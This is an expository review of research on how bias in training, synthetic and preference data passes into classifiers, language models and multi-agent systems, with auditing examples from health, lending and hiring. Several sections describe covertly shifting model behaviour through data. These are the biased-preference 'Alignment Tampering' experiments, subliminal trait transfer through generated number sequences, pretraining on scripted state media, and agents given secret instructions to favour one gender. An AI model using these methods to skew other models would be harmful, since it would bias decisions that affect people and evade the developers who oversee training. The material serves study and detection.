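The version without bias also helped them judge remedies. Training a separate network for each group produced a 23-point gap even on scans with no second deformation, because each network was trained on very unequal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. On real scans, a researcher might have blamed that gap on an undiscovered bias. Another method removed information about group from the network until it could only guess which group a patient belonged to. This left 12 points of the 22-point gap and lowered accuracy when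 there was no bias to remove.

Real data sets have no unbiased version to compare with, because they contain unmeasured bias before a researcher adds any. Suppose the best rule for a bank is wrong about 20 per cent of people, so a model should start refusing everyone in group B once clerks have mislabelled 38 per cent of the group's repayers. A researcher who flips 20 per cent of the positive labels expects no change. But if clerks had already mislabelled 30 per cent of the repayers, only 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent still have the right label. The total bias is then 44 per cent, and the model refuses the whole group. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the theory had failed, or that 20 per cent bias is enough to cause this. Stanley and colleagues also warn that real medical images contain many interacting biases, some of which people can't see, and that their results may not apply directly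 to real patients.

### The same bias in simulated and real records

Sharma and colleagues compared the two more directly by injecting the same biases into a simulated data set and their four real ones. The simulated set had 20,000 training cases with 100 features each. The real sets were Adult (about 45,000 people), the records of a bank's marketing campaign (41,000), COMPAS (6,000) and German credit (1,000). The researchers combined ten levels of missing positive cases with ten levels of missing negative cases, and separately tested ten levels of label bias. They ran each of the resulting 110 settings five times per data set.

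The three methods that stayed stable on the real data, including the two kinds of reweighting, were also stable on the simulated data. But a method that adjusts decisions after training to equalise the groups' error rates kept its level of fairness except on the German credit data, perhaps because that set is so small.

This agreement supports using simulated features to compare methods, at least for these biases. It is weaker evidence about real prejudice, because the researchers biased all five sets with the same random rule. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple rule can't recreate the biases of real records.

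They also prove a guarantee for reweighting when cases are missing. It depends on α, the size of the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. If L is a classifier's average loss on the complete data and L′ its reweighted loss on the incomplete data, then

(α²/4) × L ≤ L′ ≤ (4/α) × L.

If all four combinations are equally common, which is easy to arrange in a simulation, L′ lies between a quarter of L and four times L. Real data are rarely so balanced. In *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic Data* (Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey, 2021), the Adult test data contained 412 high-earning women and 5,331 lower-earning men. That makes α about 0.08, so the theorem guarantees only that L′ lies between 0.0015 and 52 times L. It therefore hardly explains why reweighting was stable in experiments on Adult.

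Sharma and Deshpande extend the recovery result from a simple population to arbitrary data, but they assume that the best available classifier is both fair and robust, which a bank can hardly verify from biased records.

### A simulated society

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates loan applicants who influence one another. Members of group A start with more wealth on average, and 90 per cent of them have a job, compared with 70 per cent in group B. Wealth and education make people more trusting, and those with enough trust join a network. There, their trust moves towards that of their contacts, and they sometimes exchange money. Members of group A join more often, so they gain more from these exchanges.

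The simulated bank can add prejudice by multiplying applicants' scores. At a strength of 0.4, a score of 50 becomes 70 for an applicant in group A and 30 for one in group B. The researchers combined four strengths of prejudice (0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) with four shares of group A in the population, from 50 to 80 per cent. They trained one type of model on all the data at once and another on small batches as the applications arrived.

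Even with no prejudice and groups of equal size, unequal starting conditions were enough to make the model trained on all the data miss more of the qualified applicants in group B. In the other scenarios, both types of model favoured group A. The simulation can't show at what level mild prejudice begins to matter, because its weakest non-zero setting is already severe. The labels are the simulated bank's own decisions, so a model can score well on accuracy by reproducing the bank's prejudice.

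Reweighting helped only a little in the loan simulation, but in the simulated brain scans it reduced the added gap from 22 points to less than one. The only bias in the brain scans was the correlation between group and outcome, which reweighting removes. The groups in the loan simulation also differed in jobs, homes and cars, which a model can still use after reweighting. Stanley and colleagues note that reweighting has failed on several real medical data sets, and suggest adding more biases to their simulation to find out why. A remedy that works in a simulation with one source of bias may therefore fail on hospital data with several.

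### Data generated by a model

*Model-generated data* come from a generator that learns patterns from real records and produces new records, whereas simulated data follow rules that people write. A company may use model-generated data to protect privacy or to enlarge a small data set. The generator can copy the bias in the real records, but it can also lose or exaggerate the patterns that carry that bias.

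Gupta and colleagues trained the same type of model on the real Adult records and on the output of four generators, always without the gender column. They then tested each model on real people's records.

| Training data | Men classed as high earners | Women classed as high earners | Gap before rounding | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 28% | 10% | 18 points | 0.34 |
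| GaussianCopula | 17% | 4% | 13 points | 0.24 |
| CTGAN | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 0.49 |
| CopulaGAN | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 0.84 |
| PATE-GAN | 62% | 18% | 45 points | 0.28 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the first three generators made the model fairer. But in reality 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women were high earners. The CopulaGAN model has the smallest gap because it classed hardly anyone as a high earner. It picked out only 426 people when there were 2,758 high earners, so it missed at least 84 per cent of them. With GaussianCopula the gap shrank, but the share of women classed as high earners fell from about a third of the men's share to a quarter.

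PATE-GAN more than doubled the gap. It adds random noise during training so that its output reveals little about any individual, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the disparity to this noise. They tested only one data set and one privacy level, so the result doesn't show that private generators always amplify bias.

Language models can also write tables, after reading a few example records. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested four such models. When they raised the share of Black people in the examples, the share in the generated records rose in a roughly straight line, and more steeply with 80 examples than with 20. They describe the process as a mixture:

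generated pattern ≈ (1 − α) × the model's own pattern + α × the pattern in the examples.

Suppose 10 per cent of the people a model generates without examples are Black, and 60 per cent of the people in the examples are Black. If α is 0.5, the share in the generated output is 35 per cent, and if α is 0.8, it is 50 per cent. More examples raise α, so the output follows the examples more closely, whether or not they are biased. Recasens and colleagues did not estimate α, so the formula is a way of thinking about the process.

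The models also copied links between group and outcome. When the researchers varied the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept the men's share at 50 per cent, the share among the generated women changed with it, while the share among the generated men stayed near 50 per cent. The largest model followed the change most closely. One of the smaller models even reproduced a bias that affected only combinations of race and gender. Comparisons by race alone or gender alone can miss such a bias. If 60 per cent of Black women and of white men have high incomes, but only 20 per cent of white women and of Black men do, and the four groups are the same size, then the rate is 40 per cent for women, men, Black people and white people.

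A developer can also build a generator to reduce bias. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) reports that models trained on its generated tables had a much smaller acceptance rate gap and still ranked people about as well as before. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) treats such generation as a principled way to move the training data towards a chosen fairness target. But *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) points out that fair training data don't guarantee an unbiased model. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which presents another such generator, warns that a model trained on corrected data may seem fair while operating in a biased world.

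### Training on generated data again and again

If a company trains each new generator on the output of the last one, a small distortion could grow. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* cites 2024 research in which such repeated training amplified bias over time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* that bias did not consistently increase or decrease. They mixed generated images with the original ones, trained a new generator on the mixture and repeated the process for up to ten generations. At each generation they also trained image classifiers on the mixture.

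With coloured digits, most classifiers became more accurate and the gaps between colours narrowed slightly, even when the original colours were unevenly distributed. With small photographs of animals and objects, accuracy often fell, by up to 20 per cent for the smallest network. But the differences in true positive rate between subgroups narrowed for networks trained from scratch, though some of that narrowing may have occurred only because the networks got worse at recognising the easier subgroups. Pretrained networks deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair. In a third set, where backgrounds were a strong misleading feature, accuracy tended to fall over the generations, but all the networks relied less on the backgrounds.

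Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each generation multiplies the bias by a factor that depends on the data, the network and the quality of the generator. A factor of 1.05 would widen a gap of 10 points to 16 after ten generations, while a factor of 0.95 would shrink it to 6. They did not measure these factors, so the formula describes their mixed results but can't yet predict a new case.

A study of text suggests that generated data need not strengthen a model's reliance on a misleading feature. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained the language model Llama-2-7B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. A model using this shortcut would wrongly judge that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". Zhang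 and Pavlick used a second copy of the model to write new examples, then trained the first copy further on them. This did not consistently increase the first copy's reliance on the shortcut, although they had expected it to.

Their counts suggest this is because word overlap was hardly more reliable as a shortcut in the generated data than in the original. When all the words overlapped, the answer was yes in 92 per cent of the generated examples and 90 per cent of the original ones. Complete overlap was more than twice as common among generated examples labelled yes as among original ones (3.9 per cent against 1.6 per cent), but it also became more common among examples with other labels. When Zhang and Pavlick instead selected generated examples in which the shortcut always worked, the model's accuracy on sentences where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero.

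## Do language models take on the biases of the data they are trained on?

Language models often take on the biases of their training data, but this is harder to prove than it is for a bank's lending model. A researcher can compare the group, label and decision in a loan file. A language model learns from terabytes of text in which nobody has marked the groups or outcomes, and researchers have to turn the text it produces into a number. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, add that many commercial developers disclose neither the source nor the size of their training text. Researchers therefore study models whose developers publish the data, or train a model further on text they have chosen and measure what changes.

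Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and each can add a bias or suppress one.

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. If 80 per cent of sentences that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "she", the best prediction gives "she" a probability of 0.8, the same as its share in the text. A program that always picks the most likely word will then write "she" every time, which makes its output more biased than the text.

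In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. These examples can teach the model to avoid a stereotype, but they can also pass on the leanings of whoever wrote or chose them.

In *preference training*, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This can suppress a bias that the judges dislike, but it can also strengthen a bias that they like or one that just tends to occur in good answers.

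### Political leanings in the text and in the model

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leanings of the training text and the models. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose pretraining data don't overlap. Only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents they sampled leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. Political documents were rarer in OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, where the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 6.3 to one.

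For eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they calculated the stance of the text as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

If 70 documents support more welfare and 30 oppose it, their combined stance is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models' stances are scored on the same scale, based on their answers to 239 statements from European voting advice websites, each in 72 versions.

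| Model | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after pretraining | Main pretraining text | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | Pretraining text | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | Pretraining text | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

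The average correlation over all their comparisons was 0.88. The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only eight issues. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. OLMo 3 already had much the same pattern of stances after pretraining, and the later training stages made most of those stances stronger.

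A model's stances can correlate highly with those in its training text without matching them. If the text has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on three issues and the model has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation is 1, although the model has doubled every stance. A high correlation also doesn't show that the text caused the model's stances, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. The four pretraining collections they studied correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would correlate with a collection it had never seen almost as well as with its own.

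Xu and colleagues found roughly this with opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases. Two versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated with their pretraining text at 0.57 and 0.63. A correlation of 0.63 means the text accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between cases. But GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI keeps secret, also matched three public collections of text better than it matched the opinions of surveyed Americans. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with the text they tested, perhaps because it had also learned from other languages.

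The two studies disagree about later training. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the models' opinions and their fine-tuning or preference data, perhaps because such data contain little about particular court cases. Both studies relied on language models to judge what the documents supported. If the judging model shares the leanings of the models under test, the documents will seem to match the models' opinions more closely than they do. Xu and colleagues checked 80 documents by hand, and the human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68, which leaves room for such an error.

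### When the request differs from the training text

A model can seem to amplify a bias because researchers compare its answers with the wrong part of its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this in Stable Diffusion, which learned from pictures with captions. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations and measured amplification as

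|percentage of women in generated pictures − 50| − |percentage of women in training pictures − 50|.

Women make up 25 per cent of the engineers in training pictures whose captions mention an engineer, but only 10 per cent of the engineers the model generates, which is an amplification of 15 points. But people often state gender in a caption when it is unusual for the job. Gender appears in 68 per cent of training captions for female mechanics, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. The prompts used to generate the pictures never mentioned gender. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions don't mention it either, 10 per cent show women, so on this comparison the amplification is zero.

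| Training captions used for comparison | Average apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the requests | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the requests that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation, also used as the requests | 0.68 |

So most of the apparent amplification came from the difference between captions and requests. The last figure understates the amplification, because many captions told the model which gender to draw. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the requests to captions that didn't mention gender, the figure was 2.05 points. The model therefore mostly copied the bias. That may not help its users, who still get pictures in which nine engineers in ten are men.

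The same problem can affect studies of text. People write "female mechanic" more readily than "male mechanic", so counting the genders mentioned near the word "mechanic" would overstate how many women the model should produce when a request doesn't specify gender. A result from a single wording of a request is also weak evidence, because Stable Diffusion mostly drew men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work".

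### How little text is enough?

Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of cause than correlations do. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news that the Chinese government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news about the same topics and from the same dates, and a third on ordinary web pages.

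All three versions became more favourable to the government when they answered questions in Chinese, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". The other state-controlled news covered the same events, so training on Chinese text or on Chinese politics doesn't fully explain why the scripted news had a stronger effect.

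However, 6,400 articles would probably have less effect in a model trained on millions of other Chinese documents. The effect then depends on how much of the text on a topic comes from one source. Waight and colleagues found long passages matching state media in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them. One source can also supply a large share of the text in a language in which people publish little. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

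### Biased preferences

In preference training, a comparison records which answer a judge preferred, but not why. If answers with some unwanted trait also tend to be better written, the trait becomes a misleading feature. The *reward model*, which learns to score answers from these comparisons, may then reward the trait itself. In the usual formula, the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

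1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this mostly with a harmless trait, the use of the keyword "AI". After training on biased preferences, their reward model gave answers with the keyword an average score of 5.84, and similar answers without it 5.23. By the formula, a difference of 0.61 means the answer with the keyword has a 65 per cent chance of being preferred.

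They then used the same biased preferences to train two clean models, in which the keyword had no link with quality. The share of answers containing the keyword more than doubled in Qwen3-4B, from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent, but rose only from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B.

In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues generated several answers to each request and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, without retraining the language model. An effect appeared when only 5 per cent of the comparisons were biased. This kind of selection can make a rare trait common. If one answer in ten has the trait and the reward model always favours it, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the share with the trait to 81 per cent.

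In further tests, the researchers deliberately prepared models so that their biased answers were better than their unbiased ones. The same selection then increased sexist claims and the promotion of brands. The rate of the trait rose from 11 to 33 per cent even when biased answers were only slightly better, but it did not rise when they were no better. Existing remedies limited the bias but made the answers worse. Hahm and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training.

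### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing biased passages from training text may not prevent bias if another model wrote the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed one model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it began to name the cat as its favourite animal some of the time.

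Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA is a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = original weights + (α/r) × B × A.

A and B are two narrow tables of numbers, their width, r, is called the rank, and α sets the strength of the addition. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8, a liking for eagles transferred best at rank 64, and a liking for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Transfer weakened at very low or very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

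It also depended on the standing instructions that precede a user's question. In one set of tests, the model mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so in 50 per cent with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent with none.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit traits reliably. Their explanation may not cover every case, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Both teams mostly studied fondness for animals, and a social bias might be easier or harder to transmit.

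### Is a bias gone when the answers look neutral?

Fine-tuning and preference training can make a model answer direct questions even-handedly, but it may still treat people differently when it has to choose between them. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, first asked two models yes-or-no questions about people of different ages, genders and races, such as whether a company should offer someone a job. They classed 9 to 10 per cent of 9,450 cases as biased for DeepSeek-V3 and 10 to 11 per cent for GPT-4o.

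They argue that such questions reveal little, because a cautious model answers yes for almost everyone. If two people would both get a yes, a difference in how the model treats them shows only when they compete for one place, as when a bank ranks its applicants.

The researchers therefore rewrote 70 situations, including decisions about jobs, visas and kidney transplants, as choices between three people. Each model had to divide 100 per cent among the three people, so a model with no preference would give each a third. On average, GPT-4o gave the person it favoured most 12 percentage points more than the person it favoured least. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 40 points.

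These figures measure more than prejudice. The researchers told the models to consider age, race and gender, which an employer would be unlikely to do. The candidates also differed greatly in age. In one case, patients aged 50, 80 and 90 needed the same kidney, and a doctor might have medical reasons to favour the youngest.

Across all 70 situations, a group of four DeepSeek-V3 models tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. A model that had only copied past hiring discrimination would be unlikely to favour women or Black people. The preference may come from later training or from the instructions, but the study didn't trace its source. A model's bias can therefore run in a different direction from what its pretraining text would suggest.

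A test in English can also miss a bias that appears in another language. In an audit by Waight and colleagues, nine people compared a commercial model's answers to questions about Chinese politics asked in both Chinese and English. In 75.3 per cent of comparisons, they rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. Such differences could have other causes, since people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably even without state influence. The researchers accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, and base their case on the audits and the pretraining experiment together.

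### Bias in groups of agents

Companies increasingly link several models, known as *agents*, so that one works from another's output. To test whether this amplifies bias, Li and colleagues arranged four copies of the same model in a chain. Each agent read the original question and the reasons given by all the agents before it, then divided the 100 per cent again. The researchers measured the imbalance with the Gini coefficient, which for three options is two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest shares. The table shows that difference in percentage points, calculated from their figures.

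| Model | First agent | Fourth agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 58 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 23 | 29 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 22 | 18 |
| Qwen-Max | 21 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 16 |
| Step-1-flash | 10 | 13 |

The imbalance grew in seven of the eight models, even those that began with little. Li and colleagues think that the first agent's slight and perhaps random preference comes with a written reason, which the next agent treats as evidence. In tests with two DeepSeek models, the imbalance grew less when each agent saw only the previous agent's answer. Giving the agents different professions didn't stop the imbalance from growing. An agent assigned to criticise the others' reasoning sometimes reduced the imbalance, but it usually rose again at the next step.

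One sentence of background information could also make a model favour one applicant over others. Without it, a Gemini model split its support between visa applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 almost evenly, at 40, 30 and 30 per cent. When told that innovations often come from young people, the first agent gave the youngest applicant 60 per cent, and the next three gave 70 per cent. In this example, the added sentence had a larger effect than the discussion between the agents.

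Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested newer ones on a decision task, predicting which school students would pass a course. They created the bias themselves by secretly instructing agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. Their study therefore shows how a bias spreads between agents, not whether the models had learned one from their data. They measured the effect as

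fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's.

If the instruction lowers the predicted failure rate from 40 to 25 per cent for girls and raises it from 40 to 45 per cent for boys, the shift is 20 points. The table shows the shifts in a mathematics course when every agent was instructed to favour girls. In the second system, one agent explained patterns in the data to the agent that made the predictions. The third system added an ordinary statistical model and a judge that decided between this model and the predicting agent whenever their predictions differed.

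| Model | One agent | Two agents | Three agents and a statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 30 | 23 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 39 | 50 | 37 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were the only models with which two biased agents produced a larger shift than one. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that groups amplify bias beyond the sum of the agents' separate effects. Their main example is Gemini 3 in the third system, where biasing the agents one at a time produced shifts of 8, 10 and 1 points, a total of 19, but biasing all three together produced a shift of 37. The joint shift also exceeded the sum with GPT-5.4, at 10 points against 7, but it was smaller than the sum with the other three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, the separate shifts added up to 18 points and the joint shift was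 9.

The statistical model protected well against bias when only one agent was biased, because its prediction stood whenever the predicting agent agreed with it. When all the agents were biased, the predicting agent disagreed with the model more often, so a biased judge decided more of the cases.

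## How can one tell before deployment whether the bias has taken effect?

A bank or hospital has no unbiased version of its records for comparison, so it has to look for inherited bias less directly than a researcher with simulated data can. Two American cases show how a biased model can pass the usual tests or reach the public without being tested.

### A health score that predicted the wrong outcome

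American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The model predicted how much a patient would cost, and because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

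The mechanism was label bias. The recorded costs were accurate, but they understated one group's need. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, note that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing its accuracy between the groups would not have revealed the bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that the model would have passed a conventional evaluation.

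Adding features can make such a model worse while its test results improve. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this case to study the choice of features. Living near a hospital, for instance, may raise people's costs by making visits easier, without making them sicker. A model that uses this feature predicts costs better but ranks people with good access to care above equally ill people with poor access. A developer who compares models by how well they predict costs will keep the feature.

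### A lender that copied its own decisions

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which contains the terms, describes two ways bias could have entered the company's decisions.

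Until September 2017, Earnest's score for people refinancing student loans included the average default rate at the applicant's college. The office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. The college's default rate acted as a proxy for race, but people chose the features and their weights, so no model had learned this bias from data.

The second allegation, which does concern inheritance, is that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, partly or wholly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the refinancing score without written rules, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. A model trained to repeat such decisions passes on any prejudice in them, as Rambachan and Roth showed. The office also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for *disparate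 impact*, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others.

The settlement still binds Earnest in late 2026. The company had 180 days to review its compliance, up to 90 more to correct any faults and another 60 to report, so its first report was due by about June 2026. Annual reports follow for three years.

A larger case, about hiring, is undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its tools rejected him more than 100 times. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the plaintiffs allege Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces, which would let past hiring decisions shape new ones. They also argue that a CV can reveal race, since Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College.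 Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools assess qualifications.

More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case against Workday that concerns age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues, among other things, that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the software, because people who got the job have little reason to join the suit. Testing whether a feature changes the rejection rate would require the outcomes of everyone who applied.

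### How biased test data reward the wrong model

Test data usually come from the same records as the training data and have the same faults. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients should go to intensive care. If the developer uses past admissions as the right answers for both training and testing, any bias in those admissions enters both the model and the standard the developer judges it by.

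Suppose a hospital tests two models on 100 patients from each of two groups. In each group, 50 patients have high needs. All 50 in group A had high costs, but only 30 in group B did, because the other 20 couldn't get treatment. No other patients had high costs. One model flags exactly the patients who had high costs, while a corrected model flags everyone with high needs.

| | Model that copies the records | Corrected model |
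|---|---|---|
| Patients picked in group A | 50 | 50 |
| Patients picked in group B | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy, judged by costs | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy, judged by needs | 90% | 100% |
| True positive rate gap, judged by costs | 0 points | 0 points |
| True positive rate gap, judged by needs | 40 points | 0 points |
| Apparent false alarms among group B's low-cost patients | 0% | 29% |

When tested against costs, the corrected model is less accurate and seems too generous to group B. A hospital that relies on this test will choose the model that overlooks 20 people who need help. A larger test set from the same records would give the same percentages and make the hospital more confident in the wrong choice.

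Test data can also lack the cases on which a model fails. Drukker and colleagues mention studies that leave out portable chest X-rays, which hospitals often use for sicker patients. If both the training and test data leave out these X-rays, the test can't show how the model performs on those patients. When a developer combines several public collections that contain the same images under different identifiers, some training images may reappear in the test data, which makes the model look better than it is.

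### Auditing the data or auditing the model

A data audit examines the records before training, and a model audit examines the decisions of a trained model. A data audit is easier to repeat and can point to a cause, such as false labels or missing cases. But it can't show what the model will do, because two models trained on the same records can differ in how they treat the groups. A model audit measures the decisions but doesn't explain them, and it can miss the harm if it compares them with faulty labels.

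Some measures, such as the acceptance rate gap between groups, can be applied to both the recorded labels and a model's predictions. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) compared such measures before and after training in 1,600 evaluations with five real data sets and four types of model. It found a linear relationship between the data measures and the model measures as the size and make-up of the training data changed. A developer could therefore use a quick check of the data to notice that a new batch of records is more skewed than the last. However, a linear relationship doesn't mean that the gaps in the labels and predictions are equal, and neither measure shows whether a gap in the labels is a mistake or a real difference.

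### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose a *Data Bias Profile*, which combines three measures that can be calculated without unbiased data. For underrepresentation, it subtracts the disadvantaged group's share of the records from the other group's share. In Folktables, where the shares are 11 and 89 per cent, the result is 0.78. For proxies, it uses proxy strength.

The measure of label bias is more complicated. A developer trains a model on part of the records and uses the rest to check how often it ranks someone with a positive label above someone with a negative one. With A as the advantaged group, the *separation difference* is the average of

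P(positive in A ranks above negative in B) − P(positive in B ranks above negative in A)

and

P(positive in A ranks above negative in A) − P(positive in B ranks above negative in B).

A worked example shows when this can detect false labels. Suppose each group has 50 people who would repay a loan and 50 who wouldn't, and a model ranks a repayer above a defaulter 90 per cent of the time. A clerk then picks 20 of group B's repayers at random and marks them as bad risks. Group B now has 70 recorded bad risks, and the model can't separate the 20 false ones from the remaining good risks. Measured against these records, its success rate within group B falls from 0.9 to (50 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5)/70, or 0.79. The effect on comparisons between the groups depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. The figures of 0.95 and 0.75 in the table are invented for illustration.

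| How often the model ranks | Can't tell the groups apart | Can tell the groups apart |
|---|---|---|
| Good risks in A above bad risks in B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Good risks in B above bad risks in A | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Good risks in A above bad risks in A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Good risks in B above bad risks in B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Separation difference | 0 | 0.16 |

If the model can tell the groups apart, it gives group B lower scores, and the measure rises. If the model can't tell them apart, the two halves of the measure cancel out, even though 40 per cent of group B's repayers have false labels.

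Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by adding known amounts of each bias to their data sets. This time they left the bias in the test data as well, since a developer's test data would contain it. Each measure rose when they added its own kind of bias and stayed fairly steady when they added another kind. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed when they added false labels. Weak proxies may explain this, as in the table's middle column, but the measure did change on Folktables, whose proxies are about equally weak.

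There is much less evidence that the profile predicts unfair decisions. Ceccon and colleagues compared two cases. The profile for marital status in the Adult data showed strong proxies and a large separation difference, and the trained model was very unfair. The profile for race in Folktables showed weak proxies and little sign of label bias, and the model was much less unfair. When they deleted the feature most closely related to the protected attribute, unfairness fell sharply in Adult and hardly changed in Folktables. Both results match what the profiles suggested, but two cases are too few to show how often the profile would be wrong. Ceccon and colleagues set no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and they describe the profile as a prototype.

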